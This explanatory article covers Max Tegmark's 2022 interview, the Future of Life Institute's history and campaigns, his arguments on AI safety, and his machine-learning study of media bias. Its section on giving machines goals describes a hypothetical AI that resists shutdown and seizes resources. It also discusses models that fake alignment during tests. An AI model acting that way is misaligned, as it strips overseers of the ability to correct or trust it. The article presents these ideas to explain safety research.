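# Max Tegmark on AI safety and algorithmic news selection: his 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours

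## The resolution and the Future of Life Institute

Max Tegmark is a Swedish-born physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He spent 25 years on cosmology before moving his research group to machine learning around 2016. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. In May 2022 he talked for three hours with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. Wiblin and Harris (2022) published the conversation on 1 July as episode 133 of the 80,000 Hours podcast, under a title that begins *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution*.

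Most of the interview is about AI, and three terms recur. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at essentially every intellectual task. Alignment means making a system's goals and behaviour match what people want from it. Tegmark said he would bet on AGI "and a fair bit beyond it" within his lifetime, though he did not treat superintelligence as certain.

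Early in the interview, Wiblin asked Tegmark how he chooses among so many causes. Tegmark said he roughly multiplies how much an issue matters by the chance of success, and also considers what he in particular can add. A little of his time can make a large difference to a problem, but additional time achieves less, so he divides his hours among several projects, as an investor spreads money over stocks.

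Tegmark gets impatient when people only talk. On New Year's Day 2015, he said, he made his wife a "put up or shut up" promise that he would no longer complain about anything unless he put some time into doing something about it. When he caught himself complaining that nobody took AI safety seriously, he had to act. He credits the resolution with the Future of Life Institute and its first conference, in Puerto Rico. The same rule later led him to build a news site.

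The resolution may not lead Tegmark to the same projects as the sum, which ranks causes by their likely payoff. The resolution starts from whatever annoys him, and he can keep it by dropping the complaint instead of acting on it.

### Dating the resolution

The date he gave Wiblin cannot be right. FLI held its launch event in an MIT auditorium on 24 May 2014, as Tegmark announced in *FLI launch event @ MIT* (2014), seven months before the supposed promise. The actor Alan Alda chaired a panel there on the benefits and risks of new technology. *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014), a 31 May notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University in England, independently places the launch in the week before. The Puerto Rico conference opened on 2 January 2015, too soon after the supposed promise to have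 been organized in between. The 80,000 Hours introduction to the episode opens with the 2015 resolution but, a few lines later, dates Tegmark's founding of FLI to 2014.

Tegmark (2017) writes in *Life 3.0* that his New Year's resolution was "for 2014" and describes keeping it on a book tour that January. During the tour, he and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, worked out the idea of a nonprofit for steering technology, and she insisted on a cheerful name. Over dinner in Santa Cruz on 22 January, they recruited Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist with whom Tegmark had run a physics nonprofit for over a decade. The following week, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, agreed to give up to $100,000 a year. Viktoriya Krakovna, then a graduate student at Harvard, became the fifth founder a few days later.

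Tegmark was therefore off by a year in the interview. His story is possible if he made the resolution in January 2014, since the core of the institute came together within weeks and the conference took place a year later. He celebrated the start of 2015 on a beach in Puerto Rico, just before the conference, and may have confused the two New Years.

It is harder to say how much the resolution itself contributed, because only Tegmark's word connects it to FLI. He had worried since the age of fourteen that technology was outrunning the wisdom to manage it, and had already written a chapter about that worry in his first book. He and Aguirre had also been giving away research money for ten years. He might well have founded something like FLI without the resolution, which explains the timing better than it explains why the institute exists. His account of the resolution also became more demanding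 over time. In the book, he had to give each complaint some "serious thought", and by 2022 he had to spend time on it and try to fix it.

### What FLI did, and how it was supposed to help

In 2014 few AI researchers worked on safety, and by Tegmark's account people raised AGI only "with trusted friends in a bar". He wanted the Puerto Rico conference to move the discussion "from worrying to working". The organisers collected research problems that somebody could start on at once, circulated the list for comment, and had the conference finish it. They did not ask participants to agree on how afraid to be. According to *2015*, FLI's review of that year (Conn, 2015), about 80 people attended, including leading AI researchers, industry figures and experts in economics, law and ethics. FLI kept journalists out and forbade participants to reveal who had said what, because Tegmark thought the press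 had an incentive to play up divisions.

Nearly everyone there signed an open letter endorsing the research list. The letter was meant to change the reputation of AI safety. More than 8,000 people eventually signed, including many prominent AI builders, so critics could no longer easily attribute the worry to ignorance of the field.

Elon Musk supplied the money, though he nearly decided against it. In a phone call on 27 December 2014, he told Tegmark he doubted the plan would work, because a safety programme might create a false sense of security and reckless developers might press ahead while only claiming to support it. Tegmark argued that bringing more researchers into the subject would be very valuable. After the call dropped, Musk emailed to offer $5 million and, in the same message, suggested making it $10 million. Nearly 300 teams applied, requesting about $100 million in total. In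 the first round, 37 of them shared $7 million, part of which came from the charity Open Philanthropy. FLI ran a second round in 2018, and Wiblin put the Musk-funded total at $9 million by 2022.

By 2017, Tegmark could point to scores of technical papers and dozens of workshops on AI safety. The evidence that FLI set this off comes mostly from FLI, and AI was advancing fast enough to draw people to the subject anyway. Still, FLI's peer-reviewed grant programme was a concrete change, since government funders had offered essentially nothing, and grant winners wrote many of the papers. Tegmark also counted the launch of OpenAI, then a nonprofit with a billion-dollar commitment from Musk and others, as part of this growth. Within eight years of that launch, FLI was asking OpenAI and its competitors to stop.

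The second conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, sought agreement on conduct. FLI's staff gathered opinions from dozens of existing reports, condensed them into one list and sent it to the participants a month ahead. At the meeting, small groups rewrote the items, and then everyone voted on every version. FLI kept only versions that at least 90% accepted, which left 23 principles: five on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. Some are bland, but under one, teams should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety, and under another, AI that improves itself must be strictly controlled.

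The 90% threshold let most participants endorse the whole list, but it excluded several popular items, including some of Tegmark's favourites. The principles carried no penalties. California's legislature endorsed them in 2018, but this did not bind any company. Tegmark came to believe that the industry began pushing back soon after Asilomar.

FLI addressed the public directly about weapons. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed its 2015 letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. In November 2017 FLI released *Slaughterbots*, a short film warning of cheap drones that pick out and kill people without a human decision. Tegmark worked on the film with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A sequel followed in December 2021. FLI hoped that alarmed viewers would press governments to write a treaty.

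Tegmark told Wiblin that the first film had passed a million views, while the Future of Life Institute's *Our history* gives more than 100 million across all channels, and over 10 million for the sequel. In September 2026, ministers and UN officials at a New York forum cosponsored by the institute were still calling on states to begin negotiating a treaty.

Tegmark also told Wiblin that events had vindicated the first film. He said a United Nations report showed that Turkish-made drones in Libya had "hunted down humans and killed them" because the machines had judged them to be enemies. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which issued the report in March 2021, worded it more carefully. The panel wrote that combat drones *or* autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, had hunted down retreating troops and "remotely engaged" them. It added that operators had programmed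 the autonomous weapons to attack without a data link. It did not say that a Kargu-2 had selected a human target by itself in any particular attack, or that one had killed anybody. The report supports the claim that such weapons had reached a battlefield, but not Tegmark's claim that they had killed people, although they may have done so.

In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave FLI cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. FLI opened a $25 million grant programme on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or its whole future, and set up fellowships in Buterin's name for doctoral students and postdocs who work on AI. The fellowships are meant to increase the number of AI safety researchers. Tegmark argued that every computer science department should have people working on AI safety, just as every serious university has somebody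 working on cancer research, but that somebody has to train them first.

In January 2023 the Swedish magazine *Expo* reported that FLI had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by *Nya Dagbladet*, a far-right online newspaper. Tegmark replied that FLI had learned of the newspaper's positions only during its checks, some months after the initial offer, and had then immediately revoked the grant.

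### From speeding up safety to slowing down AI

In May 2022 Tegmark told Wiblin that it was "not feasible to slow down the progress in capability", but very feasible to speed up progress in safety. He called this the wisdom race. Grants, fellowships and principles all made sense on this view. He had hoped that powerful AI would be difficult to build, which would have allowed more time. Instead, developers only had to add more data and computing power to fairly simple designs. With a lot of money in it and everyone building their own systems, he found it hard to imagine humanity deciding to stop for a while to make them safe.

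Ten months later, in March 2023, FLI asked for such a stop in an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published a couple of weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on AI labs to agree on a verifiable six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and to spend the time on a safety framework. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree.

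Part of the reason for the change was already in the interview. Tegmark had agreed with Wiblin that capabilities were outstripping even the narrow technical work on alignment, so by his own account wisdom was losing the race. He had also described arms races as traps in which each party follows its own incentives and all end up worse off, and had named better coordination as the remedy. Halting every lab at once is a form of coordination. He gave the *Guardian* much the same explanation in September 2023, saying company leaders had told him privately that they wanted to pause but that competition prevented any of them from doing so alone. On that reasoning he had been right in 2022 about any single company, and the letter was an attempt to get all of them to pause together.

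The letter drew criticism from opposite sides. FLI had cited a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, and Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote that paper, objected to how FLI used it. Mitchell said that the letter treated questionable ideas as given and that ignoring harms already under way was a privilege some people did not have. Her criticism is a little harsh, since the letter also raised propaganda and lost jobs, though its most vivid passages concern machines that might replace people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that superintelligence could kill everyone, declined to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too little.

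Even the signatories were divided. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, doubted that a six-month pause was the best idea. The psychologist Gary Marcus was more worried about propaganda than extinction. Musk predicted that the leading developers would ignore the letter.

No leading lab stopped after the letter, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that summer. Apart from the word "verifiable", the letter gave the labs no reason to trust one another, which was the difficulty Tegmark had seen in 2022.

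The letter did bring FLI a larger audience. In October 2023 Tegmark spoke at the AI Insight Forum convened by Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer, and in April 2024 he briefed members of the House of Representatives on deepfakes. FLI's position statement of June 2024 still included pausing advanced AI. In the summer of 2026, FLI reported that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had also asked for an option to slow down. That request came three years after the letter, and much happened in between, so the connection is loose at best.

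### FLI since 2025

FLI's next large appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The 2023 letter had proposed a six-month limit based on the power of one existing model. The new prohibition would have no end date and would be lifted only with broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and with strong public support. This answers the complaint that six months is too short, but somebody would now have to decide when a system counts as superintelligent and when scientists agree.

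The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry. In a poll released with the statement, 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, and 5% wanted it developed as fast as possible.

Besides issuing appeals, FLI publishes the AI Safety Index, in which outside experts give the leading AI companies letter grades for their safety practices. The index is meant to make companies compete on safety by embarrassing those that do badly. FLI called the grades "disappointing" in its December 2024 newsletter. Its *Wrapping up 2025* records a later winter edition, and another edition followed in the summer of 2026.

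Tegmark no longer runs the organisation from day to day. As of December 2026, the Future of Life Institute lists him as chair and Aguirre as chief executive. That fits Wiblin's 2022 guess that Tegmark starts things and brings in cofounders who keep them going, to which Tegmark replied, "Yeah, maybe." Aguirre now gives many of the public warnings. In Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026), he warned that unchecked development could leave machines running civilisation. A week later, in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination and asked for practical solutions as well.

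The 2026 campaigns are called "pro-human". FLI organised *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in March, and by September more than a million people had signed it. It calls for humans to stay in charge of AI, power to stay dispersed, and companies to be held responsible for the harm they do, with criminal liability for executives in the worst cases. Its unusual mix of backers includes the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America.

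FLI has since held a one-day Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, filed a brief in the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI, visited Pope Leo XIV, and agreed to help Florida's state agencies train crisis counsellors to deal with harm from AI companion apps. After the Senate midterm results, Kleinman (2026) claimed success for the movement in *The pro-human movement is winning*. Kleinman is FLI's head of US policy, so he was assessing his own campaign. The prohibition FLI wants is not law in the United States.

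Tegmark has grown more confrontational. In November 2026 he signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the AI company Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, led the effort and released the text the day before Anthropic went public, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. More than 1,000 people have signed. Two of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, appear in the group photograph from the 2017 Asilomar meeting, where participants agreed that AI teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.

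## Tegmark's argument about what makes AI safe

Tegmark told Wiblin that for AI to be safe, people have to understand how it works, and it has to pursue what they actually want as well as do what it is told. The companies and governments that control it also need the right incentives.

### Black boxes

Modern AI systems are neural networks. A developer connects many simulated neurons, and a computer adjusts billions of numerical settings until the network scores well on some measure. Developers don't write the rules that the network follows and can't simply read them off afterwards. Tegmark calls such a system a black box.

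In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Tegmark called AI progress through ever bigger black boxes "the worst-case scenario". It left less time for safety work, and he had hoped that powerful AI would instead require a design that people could understand.

Tegmark proposes that developers first train a black box, because training is very good at finding patterns. Before trusting it with human lives, they would extract what it has learned and put that into a system they can read and check. He calls this "intelligible intelligence". His example is Galileo, who as a boy could catch an apple without knowing how he did it, and later wrote down the parabola that thrown objects follow. Engineers program equations of this kind into a spacecraft's computer and can verify before launch what it will do.

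### How AI Feynman works

Tegmark's favourite example from his own group is a program that finds formulas in data, a task called symbolic regression. Udrescu and Tegmark (2019), in *AI Feynman*, gave it tables of numbers in which each row lists the values of several variables and a result, and the program had to find the formula that connects them. In principle a computer could try every possible formula, shortest first, but the number of formulas grows exponentially with length, so the search could take longer than the age of the universe. AI Feynman therefore makes the problem smaller before it searches.

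Both sides of a physics equation must have the same units, so the program can start by combining the variables into a smaller set of ratios without units. It then tries to fit a polynomial and tests short formulas by brute force. If neither works, it trains a neural network on the table so it can estimate the result at points missing from the table.

The program uses those estimates to look for ways to simplify the problem. In the symmetry test, it adds the same amount to two variables. If the result stays the same, only the difference between them matters, so one variable can replace two. In the separability test, it checks whether the formula splits into two parts that share no variables. If it does, the program starts again on each part as a new, easier problem.

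Newton's law of gravitation shows the whole sequence. The force between two masses depends on nine variables: the gravitational constant, the two masses, and three coordinates for each mass.

F = G·m₁·m₂ / [(x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)² + (z₂ − z₁)²]

The program has only the numbers. Removing the units leaves six variables, namely the mass ratio a = m₂/m₁ and five ratios of lengths: b = x₂/x₁, c = y₂/x₁, d = y₁/x₁, e = z₂/x₁ and f = z₁/x₁. The formula it has to find is now

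a / [(b − 1)² + (c − d)² + (e − f)²]

The symmetry test shows that c and d matter only through their difference, so the program replaces them with that difference, g. It replaces e and f with their difference, h, for the same reason, which leaves four variables. The separability test then splits off a from the rest. The reciprocal of what is left is (b − 1)² + g² + h², a polynomial that the program can fit directly. Multiplying the parts and undoing the substitutions gives Newton's law. This took about 100 minutes and a million rows of data, and it worked only when random errors in the force were tiny, around one part in 100,000.

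Udrescu and Tegmark tested AI Feynman on 100 equations from *The Feynman Lectures on Physics*, a well-known textbook series. It recovered all of them, while Eureqa, the best earlier software they could find, recovered 71 (their conclusion says 68%). They had tuned AI Feynman on these same equations, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. A better test was a set of 20 harder equations that they selected after they finished tuning. AI Feynman solved 90% of those and Eureqa 15%. On a third set, mostly arbitrary formulas without the regularities that AI Feynman exploits, it solved 66.7% and Eureqa 48.9%.

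### The Kepler claim

Tegmark also told Wiblin that Johannes Kepler stared at Tycho Brahe's planetary data for four years before he saw that the orbits were ellipses, and that "our code" had discovered this "in just an hour". The paper does not support the claim about the code. An ellipse is among the 20 harder equations, but the program worked from numbers its authors had generated from the formula, not from Brahe's data, and the right variables were already chosen.

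Khoo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Celestial Machine Learning*, knew of no reported machine-learning attempt to find Mars's elliptical orbit from Kepler's data, so they tried it with AI Feynman. They used his *Rudolphine Tables*, which give the planet's distance from the Sun at each angle. Without help, AI Feynman did not find the ellipse. It succeeded in 24 minutes once they supplied the sine and cosine of the angle, and in 20 minutes when they also ruled out exponentials and logarithms. Even this was easier than Kepler's problem, because he had calculated the tables from the ellipse and published them in 1627, eighteen years after he announced it.

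Most of Kepler's difficulty came earlier. A follow-up with the same main title, *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023), started from observations of the sky and needed two additional algorithms to establish that Mars moves around the Sun in a plane. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) still lists dependence on experts, especially for choosing coordinates, as a limit of such methods. In *AI Feynman 2.0*, Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020) made the program more robust to noise and bad data, typically by orders of magnitude.

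### From formulas to language models

A physics formula is close to the ideal case for Tegmark's second stage because it is short, it has a handful of variables that somebody has already named and measured, and anyone can check the answer. There is no reason to expect that what a language model has learned about tax law or French grammar will reduce to a one-line formula. AI Feynman also derived its formula from data, using small networks trained to help probe that data. It never interpreted a network that anybody wanted to use.

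In *Opening the AI black box*, a paper from Tegmark's group, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) came closer to what he had described. They trained small networks on simple algorithmic tasks, converted each network's internal states into whole numbers, searched for the rule that leads from one state to the next, and wrote that rule as Python code. The method solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4, writing programs in the ordinary way, solved 30, but it failed on 13 of the 32 that the method solved. The method did extract programs from the networks themselves, though these networks were tiny compared with a commercial language model.

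Researchers who work on large models mostly want to explain the network they have rather than replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues surveyed that work in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026). They credit it with finding readable features inside models, tracing some of the circuits that carry out particular tasks, and allowing targeted changes to behaviour. But the methods explain many behaviours only partly and are hard to scale to the most advanced systems. The survey calls the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested".

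It raises one difficulty that bears on Tegmark's plan. Many methods study a simpler stand-in for the network, but two networks can produce the same answers in different ways, so the original may contain a mechanism for deception even if the stand-in does not. Tegmark's version avoids this problem because he would deploy the simple system instead of the black box. However, the simple system would have to perform just as well, and nobody has achieved that for a large language model.

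By 2023 Tegmark was putting more weight on proof. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that the only way to guarantee control over AGI is to build it so that it provably satisfies requirements. People could then demand a proof that each action a system recommends is safe, even if the system is "inscrutable". This is a considerable retreat from intelligible intelligence, and probably a wise one, because people can check a proof without understanding the machine that produced it.

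Software is the natural place to try this. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025), which Tegmark co-authored, tested whether language models could write programs with machine-checkable proofs that the programs meet a formal specification. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications. Each model had five attempts at most of the tasks and received the proof checker's error messages after each failure. Success rates were 82% in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

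Those rates count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single model managed about 68%, 31% and 18%. The paper's most quoted advance is a rise from 68% to 96% in just over a year at proving existing Dafny programs correct, but the 2025 figure also combines several models, while the 2024 figure comes from one. The best single model reached 89%, which is still fast progress. Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. Models have improved a great deal since September 2025, and researchers have moved on to harder settings. For example, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) pairs this benchmark with one that tests proofs inside an existing codebase.

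Bursuc and colleagues also found a second weakness, which better models will not remove. In a sample of successful solutions that they inspected by hand, roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original. These proofs were valid, but they did not prove what people had intended.

This problem is much worse for AGI, because somebody would have to specify "safe for humans" in mathematics. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects doubts that anyone can do this. For example, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel points out that a proof about the real world depends on current physics, which may turn out to be wrong. Tegmark and Omohundro can answer that they would prove things about particular actions, which is easier than proving things about a whole mind. This approach works well for a sorting program, but much less well for an action whose effects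 depend on how people respond.

### Giving machines goals

Tegmark's second concern is that the same difficulty arises in ordinary language. He said that if you tell a very capable self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible, you will arrive covered in vomit and chased by helicopters. The car did exactly what you asked, but you didn't mention everything else you cared about.

Tegmark argued that almost any single open-ended goal becomes dangerous in a sufficiently powerful machine, even one as harmless as calculating digits of pi. The machine would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it could then calculate no more digits. More computers would let it calculate more digits, so it would also have a reason to acquire resources, including ones that people need. It could behave this way without malice or a fear of death. He credited the argument to earlier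 writers, among them Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Tegmark saw three difficulties in giving a machine the right goal: getting it to understand the goal, adopt it and retain it. He compared this to raising children. Small children do not understand their parents' goals and teenagers do not want them, but parents have some years in between when they have a chance to pass them on. A machine that improves itself might go through that stage too quickly for people to teach it their goals. It might also outgrow its goals later, as his own children had outgrown their Lego.

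Wiblin reasonably replied that this last risk arises only if the machine has some taste for novelty. The pi argument assumes that the machine keeps its goal at any cost, while in the Lego argument its goal changes over time. Both could be true at different stages, but Tegmark did not say what would cause a machine to shift from one to the other.

Today's language models usually grasp what a passenger means by "as fast as possible", so getting AI to understand human goals is less of a problem than it looked. It is harder to confirm that a model has adopted those goals, because a model that understands what people want can behave well in tests without sharing their aims. Barez and colleagues warn that the usual methods, which train and test a model's outward behaviour, are not robust against this kind of deception. This is the best argument for Tegmark's interest in black boxes, since looking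 inside a model may be the only way to tell whether it shares people's aims or only behaves as if it does.

Tegmark preferred a proposal by Stuart Russell, his collaborator on *Slaughterbots*, that designers give the machine no fixed goal. The machine should try to serve people while remaining uncertain about what they want, and learn this gradually from what they say and do.

A made-up example shows why that could help. Suppose a machine estimates a 60% chance that an action would benefit its owner by 10 points and a 40% chance that it would harm the owner by 10 points. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average. If the machine asks first and the owner vetoes the bad case, the average rises to 6. The machine therefore has its own reason to ask and to let the owner stop it. At 99% confidence, the advantage of asking shrinks to 0.1 points, which any delay or mistake by the owner could wipe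 out. The proposal is safest while the machine has a lot to learn, which may not be long for a superintelligence. Tegmark called it an open problem.

Much of the urgency in Tegmark's argument comes from the idea of an intelligence explosion, which he took from the mathematician Irving J. Good. Machines that can do every job can also do AI research, so each generation could build the next one faster. Wiblin objected that improvement may get harder as machines approach the best possible design, so progress may slow or level off. Tegmark agreed, but neither found this very reassuring, because progress could level off far above human ability.

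Wiblin also asked whether ordinary commercial work might be enough to make AI safe. Companies want products that do as they are told, so they may fix each problem as it appears, and alignment may improve along with capability. Tegmark thought this "totally possible" but gave it less than a 50% chance. Even at 50%, he said, humanity would have an even chance of walking towards a cliff. That risk is a good reason to do safety research, but it does not show how much to do or what to give up for it.

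### Machines that obey the wrong people

Tegmark said that getting every machine to do exactly what its owner wants would solve half the problem. He compared this situation to handing hand grenades and chainsaws to a kindergarten full of perfectly nice children. Wiblin drew a parallel with nuclear weapons, which still endanger the world even though engineers have made sure they do not go off by themselves.

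Tegmark wants "multiscale alignment", a term he took from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. It means aligning the incentives of machines, people, companies and governments with the good of humanity. Tegmark sees this as an old project. He says evolution gave people compassion, people used gossip to punish those who cheated their friends, and societies turned to laws when they grew too large for gossip to work.

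Laws fail when the regulated become stronger than the regulator. Tegmark's main example of this regulatory capture was tobacco. He said the first article linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in the 1950s, that the idea was "largely silenced" twenty years later, and that warning labels took decades. He got some of this wrong, since the landmark studies of 1950 appeared in the American and British medical associations' journals, and American cigarette packets carried warnings from 1966. But the companies did spend decades manufacturing doubt, which is the point his comparison depends on. He said oil companies had done the same over climate change.

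Tegmark did not blame individuals, because a tobacco executive who decided to stop selling cigarettes would be replaced. A company can therefore pursue an aim that few of its employees would choose. Wiblin pointed out that companies are easier to control than AI, since they consist of people and changed slowly enough for governments to learn how to restrain them. Governments still struggle to do so, and they might not have that much time with an AI system.

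Tegmark believed that technology companies had already begun to follow the tobacco industry's example. He cited *The Grey Hoodie Project*, a paper by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla that compares the two industries. It opens with an imagined public health conference where cigarette makers are the main sponsors and the keynote speaker on lung cancer has undisclosed tobacco funding. Tegmark said everyone would find that intolerable, yet AI researchers accept the equivalent at NeurIPS, their largest conference. Medical researchers are expected to disclose such funding because its influence is hard to detect, though sponsorship does not prove that anyone changed a conclusion. The same concern applies to Tegmark, since FLI's early money came from Musk and Tallinn, who both made fortunes in technology.

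His account of what happened after the Asilomar principles of 2017 is weaker. He said that the industry pushed back by steering safety work away from human extinction and towards topics that did not threaten its profits, such as racial bias in training data. Google's treatment of its own ethics researchers does not fit this. Timnit Gebru left in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on language models that FLI's pause letter later cited (she says Google fired her, Google says she resigned), and the company dismissed Margaret Mitchell two months later. Google clearly saw their work as a threat to its business. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that AI poses a risk of extinction. The companies were more willing to discuss extinction than to accept binding rules.

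Wiblin asked why companies would resist at all, since their staff and shareholders also have to live in the future they are building. Tegmark replied that it had been in everybody's interest on Easter Island not to go extinct. This is a poor example, because the islanders' descendants still live there. He gave a better general answer, which was that competing companies can fall into the same trap as countries in an arms race, and that people with limited time and information may not recognise what is good for them.

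### The EU AI Act

In June 2020 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter urging the European Commission to plan for future AI capabilities and resist industry lobbying. More than 120 people eventually signed it. Tegmark, who testified at the European Parliament in March 2022, objected to a draft of the European Union's AI Act that largely exempted general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as GPT-3 that people can use for many tasks. The draft would have placed responsibility on the European companies that built products on these systems, although they had no way to know what was inside them. Tegmark told Wiblin that the law would become a "laughingstock" if the exemption survived.

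The final Act, which came into force in August 2024, did not include it. The Act places duties on the developers of general-purpose models themselves. They must document the model, give the companies that build on it the information they need, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their developers must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

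Lobbying came close to weakening these rules. France had opposed the exemption in May 2022, which pleased Tegmark. But in November 2023, with the French start-up Mistral among the companies facing regulation, France joined Germany and Italy in arguing that developers of such models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The three countries lost, though developers may still show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice, which Meta refused to do.

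The Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, but not these duties. Tegmark won on the exemption, but the Act does not require developers to understand how their models work internally. They can meet their duties by testing how a model behaves and recording the results.

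## Measuring media bias from word choice

Tegmark also used machine learning to study the news. He told Wiblin that people on the left call Fox News biased but not *The New York Times* or CNN, while people on the right call CNN biased but not Fox. This disagreement reminded him of Einstein's relativity, and he wondered whether he could settle it by analyzing the articles themselves.

In *Machine-learning media bias* (2022), Samantha D'Alonzo, an MIT student at the time, and Tegmark tried to measure media bias from word choice. Some newspapers write "fetus" and "undocumented immigrants" where others write "unborn babies" and "illegal aliens". If such phrases can be used to identify which newspaper published an article, a computer can also use them to arrange newspapers on a map.

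Researchers had counted phrases to measure media bias before D'Alonzo and Tegmark did. According to *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (2021), the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro scored 433 newspapers in 2010 by whether they used Republican phrases such as "death tax" or Democratic ones such as "estate tax". They used speeches in Congress to identify each party's phrases. *QUOTUS* (2015) needed no such labels and did not fix the dimensions of bias in advance, but it compared which quotations outlets used. D'Alonzo and Tegmark wanted to avoid labels and preset dimensions too, while comparing journalists' own phrases.

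### From articles to a table of counts

They downloaded 3,078,624 articles that 100 news outlets had published in 2019 and 2020, and used software to sort them by topic. The topics they analysed contained 779,174 articles. They deleted everything inside quotation marks to keep the journalists' words and exclude their sources'. They also changed British spellings to American ones, so that a spelling such as "favourite" would not identify a newspaper as British.

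For each topic, the program listed the 100,000 most common phrases of one to three words and removed fragments of longer ones. "Tear" went because 87% of the time it was part of "tear gas". It also removed any phrase that came from a single newspaper more than 90% of the time. *Squawk Box*, for instance, is the name of a CNBC programme, so it identifies CNBC without revealing anything about its politics. The program gave each phrase a score for how much it helps to identify the newspaper:

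Iᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log₂[Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ Pⱼ)]

Here Iᵢ is the score of phrase i, and Σⱼ is the sum over all newspapers j. Pᵢⱼ is the share of all phrase occurrences that are phrase i in newspaper j, Pᵢ is the phrase's share across all newspapers, and Pⱼ is the newspaper's share across all phrases. A phrase that every newspaper uses at the same rate scores zero. Common phrases that newspapers use very unevenly score highest.

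D’Alonzo and Tegmark then reviewed the 1,000 highest-scoring phrases by hand. They removed duplicates, filler such as "would like", and ambiguous phrases such as "social media", which could come from a request to follow the newspaper online. For borderline cases, they sometimes read ten random articles that contained the phrase.

### From counts to positions

This leaves a table for each topic, with a row for every phrase and a column for every newspaper. D’Alonzo and Tegmark describe the whole table with a few directions:

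N̄ᵢⱼ = exp(w₀Uᵢ₀Vⱼ₀ + w₁Uᵢ₁Vⱼ₁ + w₂Uᵢ₂Vⱼ₂)

N̄ᵢⱼ is the model's expected count of phrase i in newspaper j. The small numbers 0, 1 and 2 label the directions. U is the phrase's position on a direction, V is the newspaper's position on it, and w is the direction's overall strength. The exponential function, exp, keeps every expected count above zero. Direction 0 mostly reflects how common each phrase is and how much each newspaper publishes. Directions 1 and 2 are the axes of the map. A newspaper uses a phrase more than usual if both lie on the same side of an axis, and less if they lie on opposite sides. D'Alonzo and Tegmark also tried a version that sets negative sums to zero instead of using the exponential, and kept whichever version fitted better.

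The computer adjusts w, U and V until the real table is as probable as possible. It assumes that each real count, Nᵢⱼ, follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counting separate events:

P(Nᵢⱼ = n) = e^(−N̄ᵢⱼ) · N̄ᵢⱼⁿ / n!

P is the probability that the real count equals n, e is about 2.718, and n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The real count typically differs from an expected count of 400 by about 20, and from an expected count of 4 by about 2, so the fit allows larger errors for common phrases. The usual technique, singular value decomposition, gives errors of the same size equal weight however common the phrase, and it can predict negative counts.

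An invented example shows how positions are calculated from phrase counts. Each cell gives how many times a phrase appears in a newspaper's abortion coverage, followed by the number per 100 articles.

| Phrase | Newspaper A (200 articles) | Newspaper B (100 articles) | Newspaper C (50 articles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reproductive rights" | 64 → 32 | 8 → 8 | 1 → 2 |
| "fetus" | 80 → 40 | 20 → 20 | 5 → 10 |
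| "abortion clinic" | 60 → 30 | 30 → 30 | 15 → 30 |
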